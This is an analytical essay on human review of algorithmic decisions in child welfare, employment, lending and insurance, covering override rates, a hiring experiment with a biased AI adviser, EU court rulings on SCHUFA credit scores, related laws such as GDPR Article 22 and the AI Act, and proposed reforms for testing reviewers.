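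Staff responded to the score in much the same way for Black and White children, and it was the other things they considered that narrowed the racial gap. In Kentucky's bail courts, by contrast, judges overrode low- and moderate-risk predictions more often for Black defendants than for White ones, according to earlier work by Albright that Fogliato and colleagues cite.

The gap can narrow without decisions becoming more accurate. Suppose staff investigate 10 fewer Black children than they would have by following the tool. The gap narrows by the same amount whether none of those children was in danger, and staff spared 10 families an intrusive visit, or all of them were, and staff left 10 children at risk. Nobody can tell from the records which happened, because the calls that staff closed were never investigated.

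### Why staff in Allegheny disagreed more

| | Polish job centres | Allegheny hotline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the software produced | One of three categories | A score from 1 to 20, with a flag on some calls |
| What else the reviewer had | A short interview, which also supplied most of the software's answers | The caller's account and the family's full records |
| What disagreeing required | A written justification every time | A supervisor's approval, for flagged calls only |
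| How often staff disagreed | 0.58% of all cases | 34% of flagged calls |

The last row compares different things. A flag covers only the calls with the highest placement scores and recommends an expensive response, whereas every Polish case was given a category. Still, a nearly 60-fold difference is too large for definitions alone to explain.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff in Allegheny did well partly because they kept access to the original records and had time to read them. The records were especially useful with this fault because they still contained the missing history. Polish counsellors had less to compare the result with, because most of the software's data came from the same five-minute interview. A counsellor who distrusted the result could also change an answer instead of writing a justification.

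The researchers also note that many of the hotline's staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. But experience can't be the whole explanation, because job centres in Poland also chose whom to help before 2014.

The Allegheny screen showed a score but no reasons for it, which may also have mattered. If it had listed the inputs, staff might have noticed the false zeros, but they might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

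None of these explanations has been properly tested, because the two workplaces differed in all these ways at once. But Allegheny shows that overrides can continue even when they require approval. Its staff closed about a third of flagged calls, so supervisors must have approved these decisions regularly.

### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory adviser

An experiment, unlike the Allegheny data, can assign good and bad advice at random. The European Commission's research centre ran one in 2023 with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

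The applicants were real people, but small tasks stood in for the jobs and loans. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, and to play a game in which they received money and decided how much to return. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at each task. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, while the "fair" version left them out.

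The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Those from human resources earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrower returned more money. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

- 460 chose without any AI
- 474 saw recommendations from the fair AI
- 477 saw recommendations from the generic AI, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

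The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed neither AI very closely. Even when an AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. With either AI, most would have earned significantly more by always accepting its recommendation.

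The advice still changed whom they chose. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, they favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Advice that people mostly ignore can still reverse a bias if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose that, in 100 choices between a man and a woman, participants would pick the woman 52 times on their own. If the AI changes their minds in five of those choices, always in the man's favour, they pick the woman 47 times. A reviewer can therefore reject most of a system's advice and still pass on its discrimination.

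Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. They also report that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. This resembles what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in their research on public officials, call "selective adherence", where people follow advice mainly when it fits their existing beliefs.

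Agreement rates can make a reviewer appear to follow advice selectively when he has ignored all of it. Suppose a manager picks the German applicant over the Italian in 60 out of 100 pairs and never looks at the AI's recommendations. He will agree with the AI 60 times if it always recommends the German, and 40 times if it always recommends the Italian.

Participants' stated preferences predicted their choices about as strongly in the group without AI as in the other two groups. The experiment therefore shows that people's own biases persist when they have an AI adviser, but not that the adviser makes them act on those biases more.

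### What participants said about their employers

The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals. These participants distinguished between their own biases, their employer's and society's. They saw their job as representing their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If their employer's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put their employer first.

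This suggests that a reviewer might notice discrimination and let it continue because she thinks her employer wants the result. But thirteen volunteers may not be typical, and the experiment itself didn't vary what an employer wanted, so it can't show how often people would act this way.

Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their choices or the AI's had turned out better. Without this feedback, reviewers cannot tell whether their overrides are making things worse.

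Employers can influence reliance in other ways. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on software, while having to answer to others for their decisions reduced automation bias. *When Thinking Pays Off* and *The Power of Disagreement* found that pay and encouragement can also affect reliance.

Accountability doesn't always make people more independent, though. Polish counsellors had to justify changing a recommendation but not accepting it, so accepting it was the safest course.

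### Why 5% can be good or bad

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. Reviewers override 50 of them, or 5%. Each override either corrects a mistake or creates one:

| Which 50 decisions reviewers change | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes created | Right decisions in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (for comparison) | 0 | 0 | 900 (90%) |
| Mostly wrong ones | 40 | 10 | 930 (93%) |
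| Equal numbers of right and wrong ones | 25 | 25 | 900 (90%) |
| Chosen at random | 5 | 45 | 860 (86%) |

The override rate is 5% in each of the last three rows, but accuracy rises in one, stays the same in another and falls in the third. Reviewers who overruled decisions at random would lower accuracy because most of the software's decisions were already right.

In general, if reviewers override a share *o* of decisions and are right in a share *r* of those overrides, accuracy changes by

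*o* × (2*r* − 1)

It improves only if *r* is above one half. In the second row, *r* is 40/50 = 0.8, so the gain is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or three percentage points.

The formula also shows that overrides can't change accuracy by more than the override rate, *o*, in either direction. At a rate of 0.58%, overrides would add only 0.58 percentage points to accuracy even if every one were correct. Poland's software had three categories, so a counsellor could also replace one wrong answer with another, but the limit still holds. If the software was often wrong, the formal power to change a profile could not have fixed the scheme, because counsellors used it so seldom.

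Frequent overrides don't help either if reviewers have no better information than the software, or if they have better information but don't use it, as the doctors' limited correction of the cost-based health score suggests.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose that in all 50 overrides in the last row, staff investigate a call that a hotline's software would have closed. They find five children in danger and make 45 unnecessary visits. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, but the overrides are still worthwhile if missing a child in danger is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit (45/5 = 9). The county has to decide whether it is, rather than leave that to each member of staff.

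### How to check the overrides

To find out whether its reviewers help, an organisation has to examine their agreements as well as their overrides. Suppose it asks independent experts to judge all 50 overrides in the second row and a random 100 of the 950 cases in which reviewers agreed with the software. The experts should see the evidence but not the score or the reviewer's decision, or they may defer to them too.

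The experts find that 40 of the 50 overrides were right and that six of the 100 agreements they checked were wrong. Scaled up to all 950 agreements, that makes about 57 mistakes that reviewers missed, compared with 40 that they caught. An organisation that checked only the overrides would not see the missed mistakes and would conclude that its reviewers were doing well. Adding the missed and caught mistakes also gives an estimate of 97 errors by the software, close to the true figure of 100. With a sample of only 100 agreements, the estimate is rough, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 120.

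The experts need to judge cases by what the programme is for, not by what the software predicts. Fogliato and colleagues describe research on shop managers who changed orders placed by software. Some managers were allowing for the cost of handling goods in store, which the software left out. Their changes could look like mistakes when measured against the software's objective, even if they saved the shop money. A Polish counsellor who moved a homeless man to profile 2 might likewise lower the office's success rate while giving him the help he needed.

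Another method is to reproduce the Allegheny fault deliberately, by showing reviewers some wrong scores and recording what they do. Doing this on live calls would be unethical, because a child could be hurt. Old cases with known outcomes would be safer, and would let an employer vary the time allowed or the approval rule while keeping everything else the same. The results would still need some caution, since people may take more risks with a closed file than with a live call.

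## The SCHUFA ruling and laws that require a human decision

In Poland, job-centre counsellors changed the software's result in 0.58% of cases. A counsellor formally made every decision, so a law restricting only decisions made without people might not have covered any of them. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, addressed a similar problem in a case about a refused loan. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even if someone else decides whether to lend.

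### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness for banks and landlords. It groups people with similar characteristics and predicts that each person will behave as others in the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said that the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

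This defence mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result. The GDPR also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

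OQ risked having none of these rights against either company. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically but lent no money. The lender made the decision to refuse the loan, which might not have counted as automated if an employee had signed it. Even if it had counted as automated, the lender could not have explained the score, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score affected OQ significantly because, according to the referring German court, banks refused a loan in "almost all cases" when the score was too low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

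In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at who had real authority over the loan. By its reasoning, Article 22 still covers the score if a bank employee has the formal right to approve loans but almost never uses that right.

The ruling still allows credit scoring, but an agency whose customers rely strongly on its scores must qualify for one of the three exceptions. German law at the time regulated how businesses used scores but not how agencies produced them, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether that was enough.

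### Proving that a lender relied on the score

The CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks use scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023) and did not investigate the practice itself. Other courts have had to work out how a claimant can prove that a decision relied strongly on a score, which is difficult even with good data.

Suppose 100 people with low scores apply to a bank, and it refuses 95. The bank also checks income and existing debts, and people with low scores often do badly on both checks. If staff would have refused 90 of the applicants on those facts alone, the score changed five decisions. If they would have refused only 20, it changed 75. The refusal rate is 95% in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding out what staff would have done without the score. Researchers did this at BancaMia by randomly deciding which committees saw a score. A claimant with a single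 refusal letter can't do that, and neither can SCHUFA, because it can't see how the bank makes its decisions.

German courts disagreed about what a claimant had to show. The table draws on PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* for the earlier rulings.

| Court | What was enough to show strong reliance |
| --- | --- |
| Leipzig (May 2024) | An abstract risk that the score would be decisive |
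| Munich (February 2025) and Nuremberg (June 2025), both higher courts | Specific evidence that the score had determined the decision in question |
| Bamberg (March 2025) | Letters from banks, together with the commercial use of the score |
| Bayreuth (April 2025) | The fact that lenders pay for the score, unless SCHUFA could prove otherwise |
| Federal Court of Justice (October 2026) | An adverse decision soon after SCHUFA sent the score, unless SCHUFA can prove otherwise |

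LG Bayreuth, in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), also had evidence of particular refusals, and awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations. Paying for scores would, on its own, be weak evidence that a bank relies on them heavily. If a score costs €1 and a bad loan costs €6,000, a bank that buys 1,000 scores saves money even if they prevent only one bad loan. The higher courts, however, demanded too much, because they required evidence that only the lender was likely to have. They also noted that lending law requires banks to consider income and assets, but that doesn't show how much weight staff give those factors.

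A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell four people how it weighted the factors in their scores. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned those orders because the Dresden judges had not checked whether a score had been decisive in any contract decision, dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. But it also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. Once a claimant shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that a refusal followed soon afterwards, courts will presume that it was. SCHUFA can challenge this presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026).

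In the example above, the presumption would help all 95 people whom the bank refused, whether the score changed five decisions or 75, because it doesn't measure how much the bank relied on the score. When nobody knows that, the presumption means that SCHUFA loses instead of the consumer. That is reasonable, because SCHUFA can ask its customers how they use its scores, while a consumer has no such relationship with the bank's credit department.

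If the Dresden court finds that the claimants have a right to an explanation, the information SCHUFA gave them in 2023 won't be enough. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) describes that information as tables of scores, rating grades and probabilities, with a reference to further information online.

Under the ruling, people could demand an explanation only after they had been refused a contract. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that a German law with effect from 20 November 2026 requires SCHUFA to explain its methods whether or not the score has led to a refusal. The change is part of a consumer credit act, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt. SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026 that is supposed to be easier to understand, and it plans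 to retire the old one by the end of 2028.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH, 2026) also applies the SCHUFA test. It repeated that profiling is itself an automated decision if it largely guides what a third party does and significantly affects the person.

Lenders can respond to these rulings by documenting human involvement that helps nobody. PayTechLaw advises lenders who want to stay outside Article 22 to show that they assess each application as a whole, with the score in a supporting role, and says that documented human involvement may be part of this. The file could record an employee's careful look at the applicant's income, or just a signature on a refusal that nobody reconsidered.

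### What an explanation has to contain

In an Austrian case, the CJEU considered what explanations of automated decisions must contain. A mobile phone company refused to give a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit standing was very good, the opposite of what it had apparently told the phone company.

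An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The explanation has to make clear which of the person's data the company used and how, so that they can contest the result.

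The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose she has 57 points and needs 60. Having lived at her present address for two years would add four points, and living in a richer district would add five. The company could truthfully tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years. That explanation is easy to check, but it leaves out the district, which she might have had stronger grounds to challenge. A company that chooses which change to mention can therefore give an accurate explanation that hides the most doubtful part of its model.

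Companies can no longer refuse all access to information just by claiming a trade secret. A company that claims one must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking access. The CJEU found that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Mike (2026) goes further in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, arguing that agencies can't meet their transparency duties without explainable AI.

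These explanations could help reviewers as well as applicants. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a case in which TeamBank refused a €5,000 loan to someone with no record of missed payments. SCHUFA had sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". An employee who saw only the percentage would have had as little to check as the Dutch officials who received childcare files without being told why.

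But an explanation of the score covers only part of the decision. CK wouldn't learn from it why the phone company had set its threshold where it did, or whether the company's staff could make an exception.

### What four laws require of the reviewer

Most laws on human review describe the person who must take part, but deal much less with her targets, her caseload or how her employer makes money.

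| Law | What the human part requires | Does it cover targets, workload or pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Under EU guidelines, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision | Not directly, but they can help show that a review was only a formality |
| UK data protection law | "Meaningful human involvement" | Not directly, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority and "necessary support" | Support could include time, but the articles don't mention targets or pay |
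| California's SB 1120 | A licensed clinician competent in the medical issue, who considers the individual patient | No |

The SCHUFA test makes Article 22 more sensitive to incentives than its wording suggests. If a bank gives its staff so little time that they follow the score in almost every case, that is evidence of strong reliance, whatever the bank's policy says about discretion. The bank can still keep these time limits if the scoring falls under an exception and applicants receive the safeguards that go with it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make one exception easier to use, by letting a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

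The UK has already relaxed its version of the law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about them and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The data protection regulator says in its guidance that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and must weigh it against all the available information. A reviewer who gets 16 minutes for a file that takes an hour can't weigh all the information. A regulator could therefore use workload as evidence that human involvement wasn't meaningful, but it would first have to find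 out what the workload was.

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly a design rule. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems to build them so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The high-risk list includes credit scoring, eligibility for essential public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. After a postponement, the rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027. The insurance entry doesn't mention claims, so a European insurer's equivalent of PxDx might fall outside it.

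California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing treatment on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician has to make that decision after considering the patient's own history and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the treatment. Insurers also may not use software that bases its conclusion solely on data about a group. That rule might have helped naviHealth employees when a nurse asked why her patient should match the average, but state insurance laws like this one generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, where naviHealth operated.

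Many states already required a doctor to approve medical refusals when Cigna's doctors were signing 50 of them in ten seconds. SB 1120 is clearer about what the doctor must consider, but like Medicare's rule for WISeR, it sets no minimum time for a review. Under Gail Miller's quota of 15 decisions an hour at EviCore, a specialist with the right licence and expertise would still have only four minutes for each one. Arizona's 2025 law addresses batch signing more directly. It requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation, but it doesn't regulate how the insurer measures or pays that director.

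### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that rules of this kind rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee automated decisions effectively. He surveyed 41 policy documents: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, including the Allegheny tool. Some policies restrict decisions made entirely by software, some require that staff be free to override it, and others require that staff contribute meaningfully to the decision. Green finds that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably perform any of these oversight functions.

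He thinks this makes such policies harmful as well as ineffective. A government may find it easier to defend a flawed algorithm when a person signs off on its decisions. If the system then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who signed. Companies in several of the earlier cases defended themselves in a similar way. Optum and UnitedHealth, for example, both pointed to the doctors involved, but the involvement of doctors doesn't show how much they could change.

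Green wants a government agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency would have to publish its case, and couldn't use the system until the public had a chance to review it and a democratic process had approved it. Green opposes both banning algorithms and letting them run alone. He argues that adding a reviewer doesn't make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted.

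Green's reading of the research is open to challenge. Staff at the Allegheny hotline investigated many calls whose scores were too low because of a fault, and suppliers who could adjust Credit2B's recommendations did better with small private customers. In both cases people had information the software lacked. Many failures of oversight come from conditions that employers control, so it is too pessimistic to conclude that people lack the ability to oversee automated decisions. But this objection doesn't justify the laws Green criticises, because they rarely make employers provide the right conditions. It also supports his demand for evidence about each arrangement, since a result from the Allegheny hotline may not hold in a job centre where interviews last five minutes.

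Another objection is that his test would favour the existing human process, which may never have had to pass such a test. If officials wrongly refuse 15% of claims and software with weak oversight would wrongly refuse 10%, delaying the software also harms people. An agency could limit that harm by running a trial. Suppose the software is right in 90% of cases and reviewers are expected to raise this to 93%. Comparing about 1,350 cases with review and 1,350 without would detect an improvement of that size roughly four times out of five. If an independent expert took half an hour to judge each case, the trial would need 1,350 hours of expert time, which is manageable for an agency that decides hundreds of thousands of claims.

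Democratic approval is the weaker half of Green's proposal. Members of parliament and journalists helped to drive the harsh treatment of Dutch parents, so a vote at the time might have endorsed it. Publication would probably have done more good in Australia. Before the government approved Robodebt, officials had evidence that averaging was unreliable and advice that it might be unlawful, and a duty to publish this would have made the scheme much harder to start. The proposal also covers only governments, so it would not apply to Cigna or SCHUFA.

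### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached similar conclusions about the weaknesses of human review. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists assumptions that it considers mistaken. Several apply directly to loans, care and benefits:

- The system will pass unusual cases to a person. It may not recognise that a case is unusual, or may have no way to hand it over. The EDPS says welfare software should alert staff when, for example, income records conflict with what someone has declared.
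- Automation leaves human judgement unaffected. In a study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms, their accuracy fell significantly when an AI suggested the wrong category, whatever their experience.
- A decision isn't automated if a human supervises it. Police in Durham, England, kept the final say over a tool that predicted reoffending, but in practice often followed it.
- Reviewers have the authority to disagree. When an algorithm standardised English exam grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used it.
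- People and machines do better together. They can also combine slow human work with inflexible software.

The EDPS proposes a presumption of automation for systems whose recommendations staff rely on heavily. The organisation should treat such a system as if it made the decisions itself, and design the oversight accordingly. This presumption resembles the SCHUFA test, although the EDPS says it isn't interpreting the law. It would also spare claimants from having to prove that staff rely on the system, because the organisation would have to assume that they do.

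The EDPS recognises that reviewers may fear the consequences of an override, especially if the system later proves right, and describes this as a lack of "perceived agency". That wording is too mild for workplaces where the fear is justified. Better training might reassure a reviewer who wrongly expects to get into trouble, but it can't help a case manager whose employer does count extra days against her.

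### Evidence for three practical reforms

Reformers could keep the legal definition of a human decision and change the conditions of review instead. They could plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them, publish how often reviewers override the system, and set pay that doesn't depend on refusals. The evidence is stronger for some of these measures than for others.

An employer can test reviewers by adding files with deliberately wrong recommendations to their work, provided it stops the resulting decisions before they reach anyone. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch also helps estimate how many real ones they miss. Suppose they catch 60 of 100 planted errors and correct 30 real ones in the same month. If real errors are equally easy to spot, those 30 are about 60% of the total, so there were about 50 real errors and reviewers missed about 20. The employer should also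 count the correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly change, because a reviewer who overrode everything would catch every planted error.

Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who handles 30 files a day encounters a mistake about once every three days. Planting an error in one file out of 20 would add one or two a day. Bastani and Cachon found that vigilance becomes more expensive as errors become rarer, which is indirect evidence that planting errors could help. The Allegheny fault shows that wrong scores can reveal how staff behave, but not that planting them improves later decisions.

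Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if the employer knows the right answers. Michigan's investigators accepted wages averaged over a quarter because their agency did, so the agency's own test would have counted their answers as correct. Planted errors also would not have exposed a fault in the rules behind Australia's aged care funding levels.

Published override rates are easy to collect and can show that a safeguard is hardly used, as in Poland. A higher rate is much harder to interpret, and the European loan officers who re-entered customers' debts would have reported no overrides.

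Publishing override rates could also distort them. If regulators treated 2% as suspicious and 5% as healthy, a manager could tell staff to change a few minor decisions each week. There is no good evidence that publishing them has made decisions more accurate. The error rate in a random sample of all decisions would be more useful, but it costs more to produce.

Pay that doesn't depend on refusals has the best evidence behind it, though most of that evidence comes from lending. Agarwal and Ben-David's controlled experiment and Berg and colleagues' study of altered loan applications are strong evidence that people respond to being paid for a particular answer. They don't show how much refusals of care would fall if insurers and their contractors stopped gaining from them.

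A ban on bonuses for reviewers would also be too narrow. Allstate's promise to regulators did not cover bonuses for its adjusters' superiors, and former EviCore employees described pressure to produce savings even under flat fees. A useful rule would have to cover managers' targets and the operator's contract, and someone would still need to check for wasteful approvals.

Medicare could test directly how payment affects review companies' decisions. It could pay some companies for their work and others a share of the savings, randomly assign similar regions to the two groups, and have the same auditors check samples of approvals and refusals from both. The WISeR trial has only six companies, so differences between them could easily hide the effect of the contracts. The test would need more companies or a change of contract partway through.
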